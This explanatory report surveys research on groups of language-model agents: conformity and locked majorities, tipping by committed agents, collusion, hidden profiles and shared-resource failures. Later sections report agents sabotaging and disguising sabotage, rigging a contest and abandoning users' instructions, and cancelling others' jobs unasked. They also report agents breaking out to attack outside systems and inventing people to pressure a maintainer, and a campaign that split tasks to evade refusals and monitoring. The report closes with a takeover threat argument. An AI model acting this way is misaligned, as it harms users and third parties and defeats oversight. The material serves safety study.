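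De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues ran this game with nine language models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They found that one formula describes how agents respond to such a list, and used it to predict when a group stays in a state that goes against its members' own bias. They call that state misaligned because it is contrary to what the same group chooses when it starts evenly split. The pairs of options included pizza and pasta, and the term does not imply that one option is better.

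### The response law

The collective opinion m is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. An agent that sees m picks A with probability

½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β sets how steep the S is. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and with a very large β it almost always joins whichever side is ahead. The intrinsic bias h shifts the curve sideways, so the agent has an even chance of picking A when m = −h. For an agent with h = 0.1, this happens when A trails by 45 to 55.

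The table gives the probability that an agent with β = 2 picks A.

| Share of the group supporting A | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 25% | 17% | 31% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 3% | 7% |

With h = 0.3, the probability of picking A is higher than A's current share in every row, so A gains support from all these starting points. With h = 0.1, A gains support if it starts above about 40 per cent. If it starts below that, it loses support until only 3 or 4 per cent of the group still picks it.

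Support stops changing, on average, when the agents' choices reproduce the opinion they see. If an agent picks A with probability P, its expected opinion on the scale from −1 to 1 is 2P − 1, so the condition for equilibrium is

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, this has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The group returns to 0.97 or −0.93 after a small disturbance but moves away from −0.20 in either direction. At −0.93, 96 or 97 of 100 agents support B, although all 100 lean towards A. Physicists call this state metastable because random changes would eventually move a finite group out of it, but that can take extremely long in a large group.

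### Where the contrary state disappears

As the bias h grows, the solutions at −0.20 and −0.93 move towards each other, merge and vanish. When they merge, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] only just touches the straight line m, so its slope there is 1. At any solution the slope is β(1 − m²), which equals 1 on the contrary side when m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value into the equilibrium condition and solving for h gives the largest bias that still permits a contrary state:

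h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, so a contrary state can persist with h = 0.1 but not with h = 0.3. For β = 3, h_c rises to 0.43, so a group with h = 0.3 could also lock. If β is 1 or less, no contrary state exists for any bias.

A group without a contrary state may still recover slowly. Suppose β is 2, h is 0.3, and 95 of 100 agents initially support B. According to the same equation, A regains the majority only after each agent has chosen about ten times, because support changes slowly near the point where the contrary state would have been. In a short test, this delay could look like a lock.

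Imitation alone is not enough to lock a group into a state. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy, 2020) compares two rules for simple simulated agents that reconsider less often when they hold the preferred opinion. If each agent copies one random peer, a large group almost always settles on the preferred opinion, however few agents start with it. If each agent instead joins the majority among itself and two random peers, the outcome depends on the starting share. When supporters of the preferred opinion reconsider half as often as the others, that opinion needs more than a third of the group at the start to win. Joining a local majority exaggerates the overall majority's lead, which copying one peer only reproduces. In the law for language models, β > 1 also exaggerates the lead, since a small lead of m gives an unbiased agent an expected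 opinion of about βm.

### What nine models did

The clearest example of a lock came from 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B, which chose between the phrases "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, they always settled on the first phrase. When 30 per cent started with the first phrase, some of the 25 runs ended on each phrase. When 10 per cent did, almost every run ended on the second.

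Whether a group locked depended on both the options and the model. Gemma groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" settled on "renewable energy" from every starting split. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B always settled on "gender self-identification", even from the starting splits that had locked the Gemma groups.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues then measured β and h for each of the nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. The formula fitted nearly all combinations of model and opinion pair well. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the pairs were in the metastable region, where β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than h_c. The figure was about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had weaker majority forces and fewer such pairs. Larger models tended to follow the majority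 more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

To test the boundary, they picked 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten groups per pair, with about 95 per cent of the agents initially supporting the option the model was biased against. The groups kept that option for pairs below the calculated boundary and switched back to the model's preferred option for pairs above it. This confirms that the fitted curves predict how groups behave in this game. The result is partly expected, because agents without memory can only respond to the list, and the curves already describe those responses.

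The share of metastable pairs depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. Across five introductions to the same list, the curve kept its S-shape but β and h shifted, so changing the introduction could move a pair into or out of the metastable region.

The paper calls its agents individually aligned, but its measurements don't fully support this. It estimates h from choices agents make while seeing their peers' opinions, so h may differ from what an agent would choose alone. Many pairs of options, such as cats and dogs, also have no aligned answer. The experiment does show that the starting split can determine which option a group supports when the model, prompt and options are the same.

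Mixing models may not prevent a lock, because the biases of most models in the study were positively correlated across the pairs.

### Tipping a group and tipping it back

Committed agents can push a group into a contrary state. Suppose 100 ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1 have settled on A, and committed supporters of B join them. Each ordinary agent sees everyone's opinion pooled, without knowing who is committed. If there are z committed agents per ordinary agent, the pooled opinion is

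M = (m − z)/(1 + z)

where m is now the opinion of the ordinary agents alone. They settle where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. The Methods section of the paper shows that the state supporting A vanishes when z reaches

z_c = β{1 − tanh²[β(M + h)]} − 1

Solving the two equations together gives z_c ≈ 0.28. It therefore takes about 28 committed agents to tip the 100 others, or 22 per cent of the enlarged group. Just before the group tips, about 80 of the ordinary agents still support A, so counting votes would give little warning.

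The group stays in its contrary state, at m = −0.93, after the committed agents leave, because that state does not depend on them. They can leave as soon as fewer than about 40 of the ordinary agents support A, and removing them after that point does not bring the group back. To reverse the change, an operator could add committed supporters of A. The formula gives about 11 per 100 ordinary agents, fewer than the attacker needed, because the ordinary agents are already biased toward A. Restarting the group from an even split would also work.

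With 20 committed supporters of B present, the ordinary agents may support either option, depending on which one they supported before. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. With h = 0.3, there is no lasting hysteresis. About 54 committed agents per 100 would tip the group to B, but it would return to A once they left.

The experiments showed both outcomes. When 35 committed agents joined 50 Gemma agents choosing between the two gender phrases, the group switched and did not revert after the committed agents left. When 225 joined a group choosing between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group reverted after they left. The committed agents were a large share of all agents in both cases, at 41 per cent in the first and 82 per cent in the second.

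De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues looked for the thresholds by starting with 50 ordinary agents and 30 agents committed to one option. They reduced the number of committed agents to zero, built it up to 30 for the other option, and then reversed the process. On average, the observed tipping points were close to the predictions. The group had 50 steps to settle after each change. If a step is one agent's choice, as elsewhere in the paper, each agent chose only about once before the number of committed agents changed again. Slow responses could then make the hysteresis look larger than it is.

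The paper also reports that adversarial agents can sometimes tip a group when they make up less than 10 per cent of it, and associates such low thresholds with pairs deep inside the metastable region. For groups without a bias, its formula suggests instead that the easiest to tip are near the edge of the region, where one of the two states is about to disappear. Tipping such a group takes about 4 committed agents per 100 others at β = 1.2, 19 at β = 2 and 32 at β = 3. Agents that follow the majority very closely are hard to move while most of the list still supports the old choice.

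The thresholds assume that each committed agent appears on the list once. On a site where some agents post much more than others, or where a ranking shows their posts more often, a smaller group could supply the 22 per cent of visible opinions needed to tip the rest. Whoever controls the list can therefore tip the group by changing which opinions the ordinary agents see, without adding any agents.

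Tipping also depends on the curved response. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gave each agent an explicit numerical belief, which it updated by a weighted average. As the committed share rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the majority's average opinion moved smoothly for every model tested. Averaging cannot produce a tipping point, so a designer might avoid one by changing how agents combine opinions. Each additional committed agent would still move the group a little.

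### Whether large groups lose the majority force

Earlier experiments suggested that majority-following weakens as groups grow. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used the same kind of list with ten older models and meaningless letters as options. They swapped the letters at random to remove any bias, which left β as the only parameter. Groups of 50 agents agreed in all 20 runs with GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, and in none with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku. More capable models had a larger β, with a correlation of 0.76 between β and scores on a standard test of language understanding. For most models, β fell as the list lengthened.

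Because β falls as the group grows, each model has a critical group size, above which full agreement is unlikely within a reasonable time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia put this size at the point where β has fallen to ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. Counting dissenters gives nearly the same condition. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is about Ne^(−2β), which is 1 when β = ½ ln N.

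The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. It was around 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested.

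A group above its critical size can still have a large majority. With β = 2, about 2 per cent of agents dissent at any time, or one in a group of 50 and about 20 in a group of 1,000. Under the formula, an even split becomes the resting state only when β falls below 1, although AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes groups that grow too large as splitting into two factions. The 2024 preprint initially used β = 1 to define critical size, which gave about 50 for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o.

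Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the critical size reflects a limit on how well each agent reads a long list, rather than a collective transition. In the standard physics model, β does not depend on group size, so a group with β above 1 can sustain a majority at any size. A larger group can therefore fail to sustain a majority only if β itself falls below 1.

To test this, Itkin repeated the measurements with six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities perfectly at every size, and DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. The majority force declined for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. When Itkin added the exact vote count to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force stopped declining. The count made the prompt slightly longer but did not change the choice GPT-4o was asked to make.

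The disagreement is partly about what consensus means. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia ask when the last dissenters disappear, while Itkin asks whether a majority can sustain itself. For a model whose β stays at 1.9, the ½ ln N criterion gives a critical size of about 45 agents, while Itkin's criterion gives no size limit.

The evidence on perception is mixed. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia also asked their models to name the more frequent letter in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right in at least 95 per cent of cases when the majority could be of any size, and in 80 per cent of cases with 501 letters and a nearly even split. Yet it showed no majority force when choosing an opinion. They concluded that the social wording of the prompt matters, and that the decline is not just a failure to count. In a similar check by Itkin, GPT-4o identified the more common opinion equally well at all group sizes.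 Itkin takes this as support for the perception account, but it also suggests that GPT-4o can read a long list when asked to. Perhaps some models do not count carefully unless the question requires it, and a ready-made tally helps because they no longer need to count.

Itkin also found that agents responded less to narrow majorities as the list grew, but always followed a three-to-one majority. A large group might therefore fail to agree if it starts evenly split, but remain locked in a strong majority it already has. A single β cannot describe both responses, because at β = 1 the formula predicts that agents follow a three-to-one majority only 73 per cent of the time.

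In newer models, the majority force β may not weaken as groups grow. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found no such decline for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The bias tended to shrink in larger groups, which would make them easier to lock. Their study differs from the earlier one in its models, prompt and options, so the reason for the different result is unclear. Either way, deployers cannot count on a group's size to protect it. Showing agents a running vote count could make large groups follow the majority more strongly.

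### What changes when agents do real work

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo describes the set-up of the *Science Advances* study as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Working agents operate under conditions that differ on all four points, and they rarely see a complete list of the other agents' opinions.

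Memory could slow locking without preventing it. If agents kept their previous choice half the time and otherwise followed the formula, the group would have the same stable states but take twice as long to reach them. The effect of richer memory is harder to predict. When Itkin gave DeepSeek agents a history of interactions, the latest one moved an agent's attitude 27 per cent of the way towards the other party's position, and the earlier ones together had about half as much effect. An agent that remembers its reasons for choosing A might resist a sudden majority for B, but after a long period with B in the majority, it would mostly remember reasons for B.

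The complete list is a convenient assumption because it makes the mean-field equations accurate. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, call such all-to-all contact "hardly realistic in a social context". They also argue that the broad behaviour of large systems often does not depend on the details of individual interactions, so some form of lock could survive on a more realistic network, though probably at different thresholds. In the naming game, Passaro and colleagues found that some Llama groups stayed mixed when everyone could meet or when each agent's neighbours kept changing, but agreed when each agent had a fixed set of neighbours.

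When agents can hold more than two positions, a group can fail without locking. Dhayalkar (2026, *Network Topology Does Not Matter*) asked eight models of up to 9 billion parameters to estimate how likely a claim was to be true, then to revise that estimate after reading a peer's. Across 73,080 exchanges, agents sometimes moved past the peer's estimate or away from it, which no averaging rule allows. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. For four of the models, the groups became confident in false claims regardless of the network's structure.

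The cause was a small upward drift in each exchange. If every exchange raises the average belief by 0.01, a group that starts at 0.3 becomes certain after 70 exchanges, and one that starts at 0.1 after 90. The starting point affects only how long this takes, so if an operator reset the group, it would drift back to the same false belief. But in the opinion game, a reset can permanently free a locked group.

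Agents that answer a question correctly on their own may still follow a majority that is wrong. Dolan describes an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models judged simple images, for example by saying which of two lines matched a third. Alone, the models were always right. After reading that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to give the wrong answer too, and did so more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than if it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots". A majority's influence therefore depends on who the agent thinks is in it, and a single β measured with anonymous peers does not capture this. De Marzo expects goals and rewards to make coordination easier, but the list experiments did not include them.

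In practical work, a population might become locked without any agent stating an opinion. ScienceAlert gives the hypothetical example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in their shared code. The code would then have the same role as the list of opinions, and the habit could survive even if the operator replaced every agent. Unlike the agents in the opinion game, however, coding agents can run the function and time it, which gives them a reason to depart from the majority.

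## Group failures among agents that each do their task

Even when every agent in a group does its own task competently, the group can produce an outcome that its principals would reject. The agents may have conflicting assignments, benefit together by harming someone else, fail to combine what they know, or exhaust a shared resource.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a case in which nine agents each had to send a job to service A or service B. A could complete six jobs and B two, but the agents did not know this and could not see one another's choices. All had read the same record of a recent success at A, so choosing A was reasonable for each of them. All nine did so, and only six jobs finished while B went unused. If two agents had chosen B instead, eight jobs would have finished. If each agent had picked A with probability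 0.74, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. The flooded job queue described earlier had a similar cause.

An agent can do its task competently and still behave badly. Some agents in the experiments below pursued their assignments in ways their principals would probably have forbidden.

### Conflicting assignments

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same web service, each in a different programming language. Each agent had its own machine, and the service ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, watching the agents for four hours each time.

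Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work more and more aggressively, and some disguised what they had done. Each act of sabotage gave the other agents more reason to believe they were under attack.

Anthropic sorted the endings into three types: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; and truce, where all three agents agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Truces became possible when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, the agents removed their harmful code, apologised and asked a person to step in.

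The truce rate describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done, so a high truce rate does not mean the agents avoided harm earlier in the run.

Some truces also took a decision away from the users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents arranged a contest to see which language made the service fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for metrics that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was more orderly than sabotage, but no user had agreed to the contest, and two of the three lost their projects because of it.

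### Collusion

Agents that cooperate well can harm people outside the group. In the Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition, sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Anthropic had three to eight agents play it, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

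Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other. Suppose five sellers pay 10 per item, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 80 per round. A seller that charges 13.99 wins every customer and earns 399 that round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good. Keeping the shared price for five rounds earns 400, so undercutting is less profitable if the game is likely to last that long. With n sellers, the high price can hold if the probability of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 67 per cent for three sellers and 88 per cent for eight. The public board helps sustain the high price because every seller can see a price cut immediately.

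Closing the private channel was therefore not enough to stop collusion. It may also make collusion harder to prove, since there are no messages in which the agents agree on a price. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning algorithms also came to charge inflated prices without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language-model agents, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. An operator who rewords the instructions might reduce collusion or accidentally increase it.

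When seller agents collude, their principals benefit, at least until a regulator notices. Whether this counts as a group failure depends on whether the group includes the customers.

Agents that behave alike do not always cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds and let them communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

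### Information that the group does not pool

Agents with a common goal can still choose badly if each holds different evidence. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All four know the same three points in favour of flat A, and each also knows one point in favour of flat B that the others do not. Each agent therefore knows three points for A and only one for B, although the group together knows three for A and four for B.

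Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often choose the wrong option when they face one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains that members mention facts everyone knows more often than private ones. They also tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents such choices about hiring, investment and property, with 400 runs per model. The agents discussed each choice and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of runs. Groups running the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is at best slightly above the 31 per cent expected if all four agents voted at random. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. An independent test set, HiddenBench, contains 65 hidden-profile tasks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning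 under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that it was built after a first set of such tasks showed consistent failures.

Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that agents can also trust their peers too much. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, accuracy on the route decisions fell to about 62 per cent with the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent with Mythos 5.

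The lone dissenter is an honest witness in one test and a liar in the other, so the listener should believe the first and ignore the second. Suppose the shared evidence makes option A the better choice with probability 0.8, and one agent reports that B is better. The listener should switch to B only if such reports are right more than 80 per cent of the time. A listener that assumes every source is right 90 per cent of the time will believe both the honest witness and the liar, while one that assumes 70 per cent will ignore both. No single level of trust works in both tests, so the listener needs a separate estimate for each source.

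Agents need evidence to make such estimates. The scouts built up a record over several decisions, but an agent in a one-off vote has only the argument in front of it. People can often rely on reputation, and courts discount testimony from interested parties while still protecting a lone witness. Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalent yet. Mythos 5 still did well on both tests, so a model can apparently get better at judging sources without such institutions.

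Agents without a track record to consult may respond to the wrong signals. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that hears its peers' views and then makes the final decision. The agent became less accurate when more of its peers were adversaries, when the peers were more capable, and when their arguments were longer.

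### Several users and one resource

Many people will have agents that deal with one another over ordinary matters, such as a calendar or a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four such situations and compared a coordinator, one agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. In November 2026, Paliskara and colleagues announced MAMUBench, a benchmark made up of three of the four environments, with 74 scenarios.

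The teams did worse in every environment. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5. Scores in the first two rows are shares of the best achievable result. In the third row, a success means the clinic saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who had to make room. The last row shows how often a group order or booking respected one user's explicit request.

| Shared resource | Coordinator compared with team | What helped the team |
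|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% against 30% | A lead that ranked jobs by value |
| Queue for code changes before a release | 92% against 81% | A known order of priority |
| Fully booked clinic calendar | 84% against 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice as often | No checkout while messages are unread |

In the computing-budget task, no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens of model output from a budget of 100 million. The share of agents that ever acted also fell as teams grew from four to sixteen, from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams raised their scores at every size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator.

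Some agents in these teams cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A developer who trained agents only on the group's total score could therefore teach them to interfere with other users' jobs.

In the code queue, telling the agents which changes the release manager considered most important brought Opus 5 teams to about 97 per cent, with or without a lead. The three agents rewriting one web service had no such guidance. But a priority order has to be set by someone with authority over all the users, and there may be no such person when the agents come from different companies.

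When clinic patients revealed their symptoms over several calls, the Opus 5 team failed to book some of them in time. For 80 per cent of those patients, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts. The agents often chose a later date to avoid moving a routine appointment. After Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The rate with a coordinator was 84.3 per cent, but the coordinator did not have the new instructions.

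Group orders failed because of timing. One user might ask for only a side dish, and the message nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often entered its context only after it had ordered. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders to test several remedies. A lead can supply missing priorities but can still order too early, and letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47 per cent of those reruns, compared with 46 per cent when nothing changed. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73 per cent.

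The coordinator also started with more information, because it saw every user's request in one context while each team member saw only its own. The clinic scenarios partly test how much this mattered, since in half of them each patient gave all the facts in a single call. In those scenarios, the gap between team and coordinator almost vanished for GPT-5.6 Terra but stayed at about 12 percentage points for Opus 5. Opus 5 teams also did better when their agents could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes, so more communication would not necessarily have helped.

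The results from all four environments are more realistic than those of a label game, but they do not show how often real users lose out, because the users are simulated and language models helped write every scenario. The situations that the environments simulate already exist. For example, DoorDash has released a tool that lets several people's agents add to one food order.

### Institutional remedies

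A lead, a priority order and a rule about unread messages all change how a group works without changing the model. Political economists study such arrangements among people. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026), published in December, applies their ideas to five kinds of collective failure:

- In a tragedy of the commons, members overuse a resource that all of them need.
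- Rule proliferation is the accumulation of more and more rules.
- Coordination failures occur when members' choices do not fit together.
- In an information cascade, members follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence.
- Free riders leave the work to others and share the benefit.

Anthropic had seen four of the five failures while using its own internal systems, where teams range from a few agents to thousands. This makes those four harder to dismiss as products of an artificial game. Anthropic then reproduced failures under controlled conditions and tested whether changes to rules, processes or incentives helped agents cooperate. It expects such changes to solve some of the problems, "at least in the short run", and describes its experiments as an early hint of which tools will work for agents.

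In one Minecraft experiment, agents overused resources and also made many rules. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that spent three hours in a survival world with the goal of building a thriving civilisation. Within 90 seconds, they had cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point. They spent the session in crowded shelters, rationing food with a ledger, written rules, permits and appointed operators. They sent about 5,900 messages, roughly one per agent every minute and a half. The experiment had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the rules kept the colony going or wasted the agents' time.

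Human institutions may work differently for agents. A fine or a bad reputation deters people because they have to live with the consequences, but an operator can copy, restart or reassign an agent. Rules built into the software, such as the block on checkout, can work even when an agent has nothing to lose, but they require someone to control the software that all the agents use.

### How general the failures are

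Separate research groups have found similar failures in different tasks. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at ICML 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied agents that competed for resources, passed work down a chain or made joint decisions. They report collusion-like coordination, conformity, deference to authority and agents failing to keep to their roles. These behaviours arose frequently in repeated trials under many conditions, without any instruction to produce them. The full paper, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reports that groups sometimes followed a majority or an authority rather than an expert or a predefined standard.

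This makes it unlikely that the failures are specific to one prompt or one laboratory. We cannot infer from it how common they are in deployment, because researchers choose scenarios in which a failure is possible. A resemblance to human failings can also mislead us about the cause. A team that ignores a request may look like people who do not listen, when the message arrived too late for the agent to read.

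Huang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks alone, and call for safety measures at the level of the whole system. In the clinic experiment, however, instructions to each agent were enough to close the gap. Paliskara and colleagues knew which instructions to write only because they had watched the teams fail, so testing the group may be necessary even when the fix is applied to each agent separately.

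Groups can also do much better than the same agents working alone. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. A team of four compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, beating the best human solution of 2,461 bytes. Independent agents could still do better when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress. Unlike the agents with rival users, the agents in these tasks all had the same goal and reliable feedback.

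### Whether better models will solve the problem

Newer models often coordinate better. Mythos 5 had the best record in the conflict and hidden-profile experiments. In Anthropic's game-building project, each group of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed about 900 or more changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still combined their changes.

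However, the gaps in *Worse Together* appeared with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no trouble with the individual requests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which tested eight models in groups of ten over 20 rounds, also found that cooperation did not rise with capability. Agents lost nothing by helping one another, yet groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while groups running the less capable o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. The correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because with only eight models the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

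Better reasoning may make agents less cooperative when cooperation is costly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason at length cooperated less than conventional ones in a public goods game, across seven model families. Players in this game decide how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. If four players share a pot that grows by 60 per cent, each unit paid in returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the player who paid it. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by holding back.

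Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and Mythos 5's results show that later models can do much better. But Mythos-class agents often locked rivals out before making peace with them, and more capable agents can take such forceful steps faster.

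## The argument that losing control of a group could be catastrophic

Most of the group failures in the experiments so far would cost someone a wrong answer, a high price or a lost project. Some researchers think that a group of agents beyond its operators' control could do far more harm, and might even take lasting power away from people. Their argument has four premises:

1. A group can be unsafe even if each member is safe on its own.
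2. Misbehaviour can appear in many agents at once, because it spreads between them or because they share its cause.
3. Groups that form without permission tend to pursue larger aims than their members would alone.
4. Such a group could gain enough access to do severe harm before people respond.

Much of the basis for this argument comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025). It describes three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make them more likely, and warns that a group might develop dangerous goals or abilities that no member has. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, applies the argument to three recent incidents. Anderson's argument about larger aims loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could lead indirectly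 to an AI takeover.

Some catastrophes could happen without the group having an aim of its own. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine is the cause. So even if the premise about larger aims is false, part of the danger would remain.

### Three incidents

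In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an evaluation group, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, investigated independently and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of them ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

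OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards in its public products, and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve by the permitted method. In later tests, adding the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

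The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task, but agents misbehaved in other runs that didn't have this fault.

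In the third incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the hackers got past Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude break the work into harmless-looking parts and hand them to other Claude agents. People chose the targets of this campaign, whereas nobody told the agents at OpenAI or AISI to attack outsiders.

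### Safe members and unsafe groups

The espionage campaign is the clearest example of a safeguard that works on each agent but fails on the group. An agent that refuses only requests that look harmful will not refuse when a harmful task is split into requests that look harmless. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against this kind of division. The theorem that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible together is a second example, though so far only a theoretical one.

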